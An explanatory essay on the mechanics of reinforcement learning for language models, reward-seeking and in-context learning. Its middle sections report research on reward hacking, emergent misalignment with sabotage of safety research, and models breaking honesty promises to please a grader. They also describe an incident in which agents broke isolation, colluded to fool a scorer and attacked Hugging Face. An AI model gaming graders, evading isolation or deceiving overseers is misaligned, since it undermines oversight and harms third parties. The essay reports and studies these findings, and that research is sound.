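This supports a real difference between the two kinds of training, one that the choice of training data can explain. When the researchers worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's starting probabilities and fine-tuned on those, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same result as reinforcement learning itself. Good data can therefore replace trial and error when it is available. The researchers could calculate it in the toy experiment, but for a real language model,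 the obvious way to get it is to let the model try things and see what works.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) is harder to call reinforcement learning. Like RLHF, it starts from people's comparisons, and it has the same objective. But it has no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't need to write any answers during training.

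It works by running the formula for the best penalised policy backwards. Solved for the reward, the formula becomes

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

So we can calculate an answer's reward, apart from the term with Z, from how much training raised or lowered its probability. That term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare them. In the earlier example with three answers and β at 1, the probability of A fell from 60% to 28%, and that of C rose from 10% to 34%. The implied difference in reward is log(0.34/0.10) − log(0.28/0.60), or about 1.99. The actual rewards were 0 and 2, and the small discrepancy comes from rounding.

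DPO puts these implied rewards into the loss that RLHF uses to fit its reward model. If a person preferred answer w to answer l, the loss is

−log σ( β log( π_θ(w)/π_ref(w) ) − β log( π_θ(l)/π_ref(l) ) )

Training lowers this loss by making w more probable and l less probable, relative to the starting model. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) describe this as essentially a classification problem, where the task is to predict which of two answers the person chose. They also prove that RLHF and DPO end at the same policy under ideal conditions, where optimisation is exact and the policy and reward model can express the same set of reward functions.

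Training with fresh samples usually works better, even though the reinforcement learning stage seems like a detour because sampling more answers adds no human opinion to the original choices. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same starting point, human comparisons and DPO loss throughout. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair to train on. GPT-4o judged the online version's summaries to be better, even when both versions had the same number of training steps. A round of online training also improved a model that had already finished ordinary DPO, without any new human data.

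They tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so more data was not the explanation. The one that held up best was that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn the simpler task from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that do well by that model's judgment. Supporting this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked good summaries about as well as one of equal size. Karpathy gave a similar reason for why RLHF helps at all, but he was talking about human raters. He pointed out that most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick the best of a few.

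The experiments also show that the loss formula has little to do with whether a method should be called reinforcement learning. DPO fails the trial test when it trains on a fixed set of pairs, but passes when the same loss is applied to pairs the current model has just written. Some cases fall in between. Practitioners often call preference data "on-policy" when it comes from the version of the model that existed just before preference training. In that case the model did try the answers, but it never tries again after learning from them.

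### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the starting model as a prior and the reward as evidence. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well it fits the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The best penalised policy has exactly this form, with exp(r/β) as the weight of the evidence.

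If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the effect on a model that solves a problem 10% of the time depends on β. With β at 1, a correct answer gets a weight of e, about 2.72, and a wrong one gets a weight of 1, so the success rate rises to about 23%. With β at 0.1, it rises above 99.9%. As β shrinks further, the result approaches drawing answers from the original model and throwing away the wrong ones. The correct answers keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

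This account clearly describes the target of training and explains why the penalty belongs in the objective. It is a weak argument against the name, because the algorithm still has to reach that target by trying outputs and scoring them. Swamy and colleagues prove that maximising reward with this kind of penalty is equivalent to finding the available policy closest to the Bayesian target, so the two descriptions are compatible.

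They do fit poorly with the argument from filtered fine-tuning, for which Samineni and colleagues dropped the KL penalty. Without it, every policy that always succeeds is equally good, and the objective no longer favours the Bayesian answer over the others. Shenfeld and colleagues partly resolve this by proving, in a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning without a penalty still ends at the successful policy closest to the starting model.

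### Does the training add anything?

If training only reweights what the starting model could already do, it should make successes more frequent without making new ones possible. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a starting model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. It would score 5% with one attempt per problem and over 99% with 128. A trained model that always solves 80 of the problems and never solves the other 20 would score 80% with either number of attempts.

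Real models behaved somewhat like this. Yue and colleagues compared open models of up to 32 billion weights before and after RLVR, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the untrained 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more problems at 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models could solve. Each model had solved 25 of these, and they found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the untrained model's problems and 23 of the trained model's.

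They concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach but narrows the range of problems it can solve, while imitating a stronger model could extend that range. They contrasted RLVR with game-playing programs that discover new strategies, and suggested that longer training and interaction over several turns might work better.

Clay and colleagues replied in August 2026 with experiments that controlled how often a model succeeded before training. They trained models to produce one exact quotation from a film and rewarded only the complete quotation. A model that produced it 3.5% of the time before training reached 99.9%, one that started at 0.5% reached 10%, and one that started at zero stayed at zero. When they gave partial credit based on how few letters had to change to turn the output into the quotation, the model that had stalled at 10% reached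 nearly 50%.

Clay and colleagues found a larger effect on a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. A model with 7 billion weights solved it in about 4% of 128 attempts. Training with a right-or-wrong reward raised this to 10%, and training with credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92%. They take this to show that the limit Yue and colleagues found comes from sparse rewards, and that reinforcement learning itself can teach new behaviour.

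The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim. Partial credit turned a rare success into a common one, which is impressive, but the model could already solve the problem occasionally before training, so it did not reach 92% from nothing. When the researchers first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, so that its success rate started at zero, it relearned some of the steps with partial credit but never produced a complete solution. The experiment also used only one problem, and the researchers had to know the solution to decide which steps earned credit.

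Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, separates two things a model may lack, individual skills and the ability to combine them. Her models applied two operations to strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. The first operation turns 48213 into 82134, and the second turns that into 12134. She trained three small models on each operation separately until they were nearly perfect at both, then applied GRPO to problems that required two to four operations in a row.

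Before GRPO, none of the three models solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Two learned nothing from the training because they never produced a correct solution to reward. The third reached an average success rate of 48%. Qu found in its training logs that it could already solve 6 of 2,000 training problems before GRPO, which was apparently enough for it to learn from. She also gave the models 100 worked examples of combined operations before GRPO. GRPO then raised the success rate of one of the two that had failed from 6% to 45% with a single attempt, and from 18% to 48% with 64 attempts. In this case, the training extended what the model could do within a realistic number of attempts.

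According to Qu, the effect depends on the starting model, and this explains most of the apparent conflict. If a model already succeeds fairly often, training mainly makes it more reliable. If it succeeds rarely, training can bring new problems within reach. If it never succeeds, it never earns a reward for complete success, so training has no successes to reinforce. None of this counts against the name, because Thorndike's cats had the same limitation. A cat that never happened to turn the button never got out of the box, so there was no response for satisfaction to strengthen.

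Some Qwen models get better at mathematics even when their rewards are random numbers. If random rewards worked as well as real ones, the training would fail the improvement test, since the feedback would not be what improved the model. Clay and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 mathematics prompts and a Qwen model that was already good at mathematics. They argue that the answers a model gives most often also collect the most random reward, so training makes those answers even more common, and this model's most common answers were already good. With 10,000 varied prompts, the same model improved little on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K after training with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. The effect is real, but it seems to need a narrow set of prompts and a model that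 already tends to be right.

### Training with tools

The bandit objection is much weaker when a model acts over many steps. Suppose developers train a model to repair a program. It runs the program's tests, reads the error message, edits a file and runs the tests again, perhaps dozens of times. It receives a reward at the end if all the tests pass. If it deletes a file at the third step, the file is missing at the tenth. The text so far now includes error messages from a computer that the model does not control, and omits things that matter, such as the contents of files it has not opened, so the assumption that the state is only the model's own string of actions fails. The other assumption can still hold, because developers can use GRPO and give every token in the run the same advantage. This assigns credit crudely over dozens of steps, but the actions do affect later situations, as the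 delay test requires.

A conversation can work in the same way if training includes the user's replies. Clay and colleagues restricted their study to single answers because the next state in a dialogue depends on what the person does. Lambert treats training over several turns as a possible extension of the usual one-step setup. According to The Decoder, Karpathy sees promise in environments where a model can act and observe the consequences, which would make language model training more like what he admired in AlphaGo.

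The table applies the four tests to each method in its usual form. For RLHF and RLVR, the delay test result assumes that the whole answer is one action.

| Method | Trial | Scoring | Improvement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Pass: the model writes the answers | Pass: a reward model gives each a number | Pass, though a higher score may not mean a better answer | Fail |
| DPO on fixed pairs | Fail: no new answers during training | Partial: people mark the better of two answers | Pass, by the implied reward | Fail |
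| RLVR | Pass: the model writes the answers | Pass: a program marks each right or wrong | Pass, if the model sometimes succeeds or gets partial credit | Fail |
| Multi-step agent training | Pass: the model chooses its own steps | Pass: a check scores the outcome | Pass, on the same condition as RLVR | Pass: each step can change what the model meets later |

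## Does a trained model seek reward, as the name suggests?

"Reinforcement learning" describes how training changed a model's weights. A reader who hears that developers "rewarded" a model may also suppose that the model received something, that it wanted the reward, that getting it felt good, and that the model is an agent with aims of its own. These are separate claims. Anyone can check whether the model received anything by looking at the training algorithm, but finding out whether a trained model's behaviour is aimed at reward takes experiments.

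### Where the reward goes

In the policy-gradient step, the reward enters only through the multiplier that scales the change in weights. The reward is computed after the model finishes its answer, and it goes to the training algorithm. The next time the model runs, its weights are slightly different, but its input need not contain any trace of the reward.

In GRPO, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change training. In the earlier example, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 gave advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Suppose the developers instead give 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The mean is now −0.5, the standard deviation is still 0.5, and the advantages are again +1, −1, −1 and +1. Given the same random choices of tokens, the two schemes produce exactly the same weights, even though the first would be described as giving rewards and the second as giving only punishments.

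Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, illustrates training by imagining that the model is conscious. It wakes up with no memories, takes some actions and falls unconscious, then wakes up again with no memories but slightly different tendencies. It never sees a reward. People often compare this training to teaching a dog to sit by giving it biscuits. Ringer's alternative is to ask 100 dogs to sit, breed from those that do and kill the rest. Eventually there is a dog that sits on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit. This analogy exaggerates a little, because training adjusts one set of weights many times and doesn't choose among a population, but it is right that the model is never given a reward.

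In the textbook, the reward comes to the learner from its environment, and the learner includes whatever updates the policy. For Michie's matchboxes, the learner is the boxes together with the operator's rule for adding beads. Similarly, a language model and its training algorithm together receive the reward, and the model alone doesn't have to. The model can still get information about its reward as text. Developers can write a score into the context, as some experiments with fixed weights do, and a model that runs software tests sees whether they pass.

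### Wishful names

Misleading names are an old problem in AI. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. Naming a routine after its purpose is useful in ordinary programming, because programmers already know how to achieve that purpose. But a researcher who names the main loop of an experimental program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, he called this mistake "wishful mnemonics". He also thought that the behaviourists had ruined several words by tampering with them, especially "learning".

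In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner (2024) applies the warning to current research on AI risk. His long list of suspect terms includes "reward", "agent", "training" and "learning". He considers "reinforcement" better than "reward", though not perfectly neutral. Turner, who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours to such word games.

Some readers replied that the words do little harm to people who know the mathematics. One wrote that they read "expectation" as a weighted average, not an inner state of anticipation, and suggested criticising bad arguments instead of vocabulary. Another defended a well-known argument about AI risk that uses "reward" heavily, and claimed it would hold up just as well if the word were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement".

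That substitution is close to McDermott's own test, and it seems fair. "Developers rewarded the model for correct answers" passes easily, since it only means that they made correct answers more probable. "The model will deceive people to get more reward" is harder to justify, because once we replace "reward" with G0034, it is no longer obvious why a model would try to get it. The claim may still be true, but it needs support.

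### Habits and goals

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that training does not normally produce a "reward optimizer", a system whose main aim is reward. Such a system would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, and these are mostly about rubbish and bins. The robot may later work out that the button changes it. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because no press has ever strengthened a thought about the button.

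A common objection is that training selects for high reward, so we should expect it to produce something that aims at high reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for passing on genes and did not produce animals that aim at that. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for aiming at anything that always accompanies reward. If the bin is the only red object around, training favours a robot that heads for red objects as much as one that heads for bins.

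Ringer gives a real case from the video game CoinRun. Researchers rewarded a program for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the program still ran to the right, a habit it had learned when doing so brought reward.

Turner limited his argument to a family of algorithms that includes PPO, and he said he had not yet analysed what changes when the system starts as a pretrained language model. This matters because the robot starts with no idea of reward, whereas a language model has usually processed a great deal of text about graders, software tests and reinforcement learning before its first reward arrives. Suppose it generates the thought "the tests only check these three cases" during a coding task and then writes code for those three cases. A high score strengthens the thought along with the code. Over thousands of varied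 tasks, working out what the grader checks may be the one approach that helps with all of them. Turner allowed for something like this, and described how a person who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be could come to care about reward itself.

A model that has a concept of graders could aim at a grade that never enters its context, just as a person can work hard for a good reference they will never read. So even if a model never sees the reward, "get more reward" could still be the goal it learns, though Ringer thought it obvious that it could not.

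High scores don't show whether a model is seeking reward or has learned a habit that happens to be rewarded. If a grader rewards code that passes tests, a model that habitually writes such code will write the same code as one that is trying to satisfy the grader. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change what the model believes about the grader while keeping the task the same. The model's behaviour should change if it is aimed at the grader and stay the same if it comes from a fixed habit.

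### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describe this experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Without this conflict between the grader and the other authority, a model that learned that the grader likes a certain coding style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake.

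The researchers first tried the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, each model's behaviour followed the authority it had been trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. One task required the model to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete the work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

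The model's behavior in the 9% condition comes close to meeting Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. The documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done, but the model usually left it undone and kept the promise, which it believed the grader would reward. However, this is only one task, and Turner's definition requires a system to make such choices reliably.

The results on 14 coding evaluations make it less likely that the later version had just absorbed the documents better. The models' tendency to side with the grader generally grew over the training run, while their choices in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. Better absorption should have affected both. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on tests in other training. These versions shifted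 towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

Some evidence also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader, and that working against this representation changes the model's behaviour and lowers its reward in training. This supports the same conclusion as the behavioural evidence, but more weakly, because interfering with a network can do general damage.

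### What reward hacking shows

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend, such as passing a test without solving the problem. A habit can explain much of it, though people often cite it as proof that models want reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), models answered a question and then graded their own answer, and the grade was their reward. The reward quickly rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while accuracy stayed around 0.05. Training made high grades more probable because answers with high grades got the largest multipliers. This can happen without the model having any concept of reward. One model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades and still got about 75% of its arithmetic right.

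Reward hacking can also affect how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to reason about harmful goals and to sabotage safety research. When the researchers added a prompt that described the cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. This account follows the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026).

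The exploit earned its reward whether or not a sentence in the prompt permitted it. If training simply taught a model to seek reward, that sentence should have made little difference to what else the model learned. Turner's view that a high score strengthens whatever computations produced the answer fits the result better, because those computations could well be different when a model cheats with permission and when it cheats without it. The result doesn't rule out reward-seeking, but it does mean that knowing what earned the reward isn't enough to tell what a model has learned.

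Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so the model had to cheat to pass. On average over five training runs, the models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in three evaluations, but those whose prompts permitted cheating scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

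They then tried giving the permission in advance, by fine-tuning the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to approve of reward hacking, and still did so under hostile questioning. But when it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

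This raises a concern about the result from Højmark and colleagues, who also used invented documents to change beliefs. A model can evidently state a belief that doesn't have the expected effect on its later training. But Højmark and colleagues measured their models' behavior rather than their stated beliefs. If the documents had failed to change the model's beliefs, we would expect a small gap between the two copies, but the gap for the late version of o3 was 78 points.

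The effect of permission is not fully settled. Golechha and colleagues built a similar set of tests in 2026 and found no measurable benefit from permission in the models they tried. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide this kind of misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test of hacking skills in which many tasks were impossible by mistake. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages and cooperated on ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR judged that the attack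 seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the scorer worked, and less at stealing answers.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. METR believes submitting these answers would have worked. But the agents thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer, and over the following days they put much of their effort into getting round this check, which OpenAI had not implemented. So their behaviour depended on what they believed about the scorer, even though the belief was false, as we would expect if they were pursuing the score.

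If training taught the models to investigate the scorer whenever a task proved too hard, we could still call this behavior a habit. But it adapts to new beliefs, finds new methods and persists for days, so it also has most of the features we normally associate with having a goal.

The agents' behaviour fits less well with the idea that each wanted a high score for itself. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. This may be partly because they had little to lose, since other agents recruited ones that had almost used up their budget. METR also found a general inclination to help peers. A score on a benchmark like this one doesn't normally change any weights, so the agents were pursuing something that resembled a training reward but wasn't one.

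METR based much of this on the agents' written reasoning, and there was so much of it that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI models that were often unreliable. It did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The incident therefore shows that these systems pursued a score, but not whether earlier rewards for high scores had made them do so.

### Wanting, agency and feeling

Some models act on beliefs about their grader in at least some situations. Højmark and colleagues measured this mainly in coding, where developers use a lot of reinforcement learning and the grading is often easy to guess. They point out that the same model might behave differently in ordinary conversation. They also leave open why a model follows the grader. It might treat approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights, and their method gives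 the same result either way. An experimenter could test which it is by trying to convince a model that a high score would no longer protect it from changes, and seeing whether it still pursued the score.

The textbook uses "agent" for whatever chooses the actions, which would include a thermostat. In everyday use, the word suggests something that keeps to an aim when circumstances change. The systems in OpenAI's test divided up work and switched methods when one failed, so there is good reason to call them agents in that sense too. But that reason comes from their behavior, and the name of the training method adds no support. Michie's matchboxes learned by reinforcement and had no aims, while a model trained only to imitate human experts might well act like an agent if software let it take many steps in a row.

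The name isn't evidence that a model feels anything, either. Thorndike and Skinner defined their terms by behaviour, so even in animal research the terms don't describe what the animal feels. Turner points out that the pleasant associations of "reward" come from ordinary English. He doubts that pleasure and the brain's reward signals are the same thing even in people, though he admits he doesn't know how they are related.

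In the GRPO example, scoring with rewards and scoring with punishments produced the same model. The training was the same under both schemes, so we can't infer from the words "reward" and "punishment" whether it was pleasant or painful for the model. Whether language models feel anything is a separate question, and we can't answer it from the numbers a developer chose.

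## Do models learn from examples in a conversation, or only recognise the task?

In-context learning is when a model does better at a task because its context contains a few examples, although its weights stay fixed. This works for many tasks. Suppose a user pastes in sixteen film reviews, labels each "positive" or "negative", and adds a seventeenth without a label. A competent model will usually label it correctly. It may have worked out from the sixteen pairs how reviews correspond to labels, which would be task learning. Or it could already judge film reviews because of its training, and needed the examples only to tell what the user wanted, which would be task recognition.

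"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, left open whether the model learns from the examples in its prompt or only recognises the task. Performance improved with the number of examples, which fits both explanations, because more examples improve learning in ordinary training and also make a task easier to recognise.

Wrong labels can help show whether a model learns from the examples or only recognises the task. If it learns from them, its performance should fall towards guessing when the labels are random, because there is nothing to learn. If the labels are reversed, so that every favourable review is "negative", it should start to reverse its answers too. A model that only recognises the task should do about as well as before in both cases, because the context still shows film reviews followed by "positive" and "negative".

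### Random labels and reversed labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the test with random labels on six language models, the largest of them GPT-3 with 175 billion weights. They used 26 sets of questions on topics such as sentiment, paraphrase and hate speech, and normally put 16 examples in each context. Scores were 0 to 5 percentage points lower with random labels than with correct ones. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice questions.

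In a task with two labels, random labels are still right about half the time, but Min and colleagues also tried examples in which every label was wrong. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the improvement from correct examples. In classification, its score fell by nearly 10 points but was still higher than with no examples.

Other changes lowered scores more. When the researchers replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of their setups. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The researchers concluded that examples help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels are possible and how to lay out the answer. This strongly supports task recognition, at least in those models.

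Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, gave models examples with reversed labels. They used six tasks with two labels each and 16 examples per label. The correct answers in the test stayed the same, so a model that followed the reversed examples would score below 50%. Small models hardly changed their answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct examples to 22.5% with fully reversed ones. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer, so its score fell by about 84% of the drop that full reversal would have caused.

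Wei and colleagues concluded that models gain the ability to override what they learned in training as they get larger. Their evidence is suggestive but a little circular. They counted the largest GPT-3 as a small model because it behaved like one, with accuracy dropping only to the level of guessing, and OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002. Google's PaLM models allow a cleaner comparison because the three versions had the same training data and differed only in size. With reversed labels, their accuracy fell as low as 31%.

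They also replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", so that the labels no longer revealed the task. This reduced large models' accuracy only slightly, and small models' accuracy by more. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM versions with 8 billion and 62 billion weights scored close to chance, while the one with 540 billion did much better.

These results show that large models do use the labels, which Min and colleagues had doubted, but not that they learned very much from them. A model whose training already lets it tell a favourable review from an unfavourable one only has to learn from the examples which label goes with which kind. So the model plausibly both recognised the task and learned something from the examples.

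Further training to follow instructions had mixed effects. It improved the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points on the "foo" and "bar" tasks, but with reversed labels, none of the instruction-trained versions scored below guessing. This could matter for chatbots, which have all had this general kind of training. If a user gives a familiar word an unfamiliar meaning, the model may keep returning to the usual one. However, the models tested are from 2022, and current ones may be less prone to this.

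### A task from private messages

Accuracy can miss some of the effect of bad labels. Suppose a model choosing between two labels gives the correct one a probability of 95% after examples with correct labels and 55% after examples with random labels. It answers correctly both times, so its accuracy doesn't change, even though it has become much less certain.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) therefore also measured the probabilities in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They tested open Falcon, LLaMa and LLaMa-2 models on nine tasks, with every number of examples from zero to the most that fit in the context. When correctly labelled examples helped, random labels almost always gave significantly worse results. The largest model, LLaMa-2 with 70 billion weights, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. When it sorted news articles by topic,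 random labels lowered the average log likelihood of the correct answer by 0.80, which means the typical probability fell by more than half.

Kossen and colleagues give several reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect from random labels. Min and colleagues measured accuracy, which hid much of the change, and they used at most 16 examples, while random labels do more damage when there are more of them. Larger models also react more, and only one of the models they tested had over 20 billion weights. On some tasks, those models may have been close to guessing even with correct labels, in which case wrong labels could not make them much worse.

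The new results also showed task recognition. Small Falcon models sometimes judged film reviews better after examples with random labels than with no examples, though correct labels helped them more.

The most informative experiment used a task that no model could have seen in training. Two of the researchers gave LLaMa-2 models labelled examples of private messages they had written to each other, then asked the models to identify the sender of a new one. The models did significantly better than guessing and improved with more examples, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Training may well have given them a general idea of how to tell writers apart, but they could only have learned how these two people write from the examples in the context.

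The models had to work out an unfamiliar rule from the examples. A defender of task recognition could reply that they recognised the task "tell two writers apart" and then filled in the details, but those details are the rule. If recognition includes working out such a rule, it is not an alternative explanation to learning.

The second half of the paper's title comes from comparing the models with an idealised learner. Such a learner would use the labels, follow any consistent rule given enough data, and count all its data equally. Language models generally did only the first. When the examples contradicted a preference from pretraining, performance levelled off before the model fully adopted the new rule, and the extra instructions the researchers tried helped but didn't solve the problem. The models also relied more on examples near the end of the context.

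That last habit is a defect if the examples are a random sample, because their order then carries no information. It may be useful in a conversation, where a user who first asks for miles and later asks for kilometres normally wants kilometres from then on.

### How recognition could work

If a model can recognise a task from examples whose labels are wrong, we would like to know how. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, give a mathematical account. They treat the pretraining text as a mixture of many hidden tasks. Some passages are reviews with verdicts, others are quiz questions with answers, and nothing in the text marks which is which. To predict the next token well, a model has to infer the task from what came before. Bayes's rule gives the ideal inference:

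P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) · P(examples | task)

Suppose the task of labelling film reviews has a starting probability of 1%, and a single alternative has the other 99%. If each example is four times as probable under the review task as under the alternative, then after k examples the odds in favour of the review task are 4ᵏ to 99. Four examples raise its probability to about 72%, five to 91%, and eight to 99.8%. After eight examples, the model labels the next review almost exactly as it would if that probability were 100%.

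Wies and colleagues prove a general version of this. The odds against the correct task shrink exponentially as examples are added, and faster if the tasks are very different from one another. The proof still works when someone flips the labels at random. In the example, a wrong label weakens the evidence a little, but a film review followed by the word "positive" is still far more likely to come from a collection of labelled reviews than from a quiz. This would explain why wrong labels did so little harm in Min and colleagues' experiments. Wies and colleagues describe in-context learning, in their setting, as "more about identifying the task than about learning it".

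However, the setting leaves out the cases in which labels matter most. The proof assumes that every token has at least some minimum probability under every task, which limits how far a single label can shift the odds. It then requires the tasks to differ by more than that limit. Labelling reviews correctly and labelling them the wrong way round differ only in the label, so the assumptions rule out having both tasks in the mixture. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the reversed labels that Wei and colleagues used. It also covers only tasks that were part of pretraining. Wies and colleagues acknowledge that models seem able to learn other tasks in context, and leave extending their results to those tasks as an open question.

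Identifying a task can be a way of learning it. A statistician estimating how often a bent coin lands heads can list every possible frequency and use the tosses to choose among them. We would normally say the statistician learned the coin's bias, even though the answer was on the list from the start. Similarly, if a model's hidden tasks included a separate one for every pair of writing styles, selecting the right one would amount to learning how two particular people write. Recognition seems different from learning only when the list is short and each item is a complete skill.

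### What the formal definition requires

Computer scientists have a definition of learning that avoids the question of mechanism. Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1984, and it goes by the name of "probably approximately correct" learning, or PAC learning. A learner receives randomly drawn examples and then has to label new cases. It counts as having learned if, given enough examples,

P(error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

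Here ε is the error rate we will tolerate, and δ is the chance we accept that an unlucky draw of examples will leave the learner above that rate. With ε at 5% and δ at 1%, the learner must get at least 95% of new cases right in at least 99 out of 100 draws of the examples. The full definition requires the learner to meet the target for any ε and δ above zero, though smaller values may take more examples.

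Wies and colleagues adapted the PAC definition of learnability to a model with fixed weights. Their version requires enough pretraining text as well as enough examples in the context, and it compares the model's errors with those of the best possible predictor, since some tasks are partly random. They proved that in-context learning satisfies this definition under their assumptions, and they explain the process as identifying a task. The two claims are compatible because the definition covers only how often the learner is right after seeing examples, not how much of the skill it had beforehand.

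*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (De Wynter, 2025), an ICLR 2026 paper, builds on this. We can treat a fixed model and the examples in its context as a single function that takes a new case and returns a label. PAC learning places no restriction on how a learner reaches its answers, so this function could count as a learner. We need experiments to find out whether it keeps its errors low enough.

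In the usual version of the definition, which Wies and colleagues also follow, the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. De Wynter's version also requires the bound on errors to hold under a different distribution. A child who practised adding two-digit numbers would pass the usual test by adding other two-digit numbers, but de Wynter's test would also include longer numbers.

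De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5. The problems came from small randomised programs, to reduce the chance that they had appeared in the models' training data. Each prompt contained 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 examples, and the prompts were written in several styles. The main results cover 1.89 million predictions per model. De Wynter deliberately gave 5% of the cases a wrong label, so a model that had learned the rule should score about 95%.

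Eight of the nine tasks had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would score about 50% on those. The table shows six of the nine tasks. The third column gives the average score across the language models with the best prompt and number of examples. The last column gives the best score from three conventional methods, including decision trees.

| Task | Question | Language models | Conventional method |
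|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Does a string of 0s and 1s contain an even number of 0s? | 80% | 95% |
| Pattern matching | Does a string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 87% |
| Reversal | Is one string the reverse of another? | 61% | 72% |
| Stack | Do these operations turn one stack of symbols into another? | 73% | 72% |
| Maze | Do these moves lead from the start to the exit? | 63% | Not tested |
| Vending machine | What is the balance after these payments and purchases? | 16% | Not tested |

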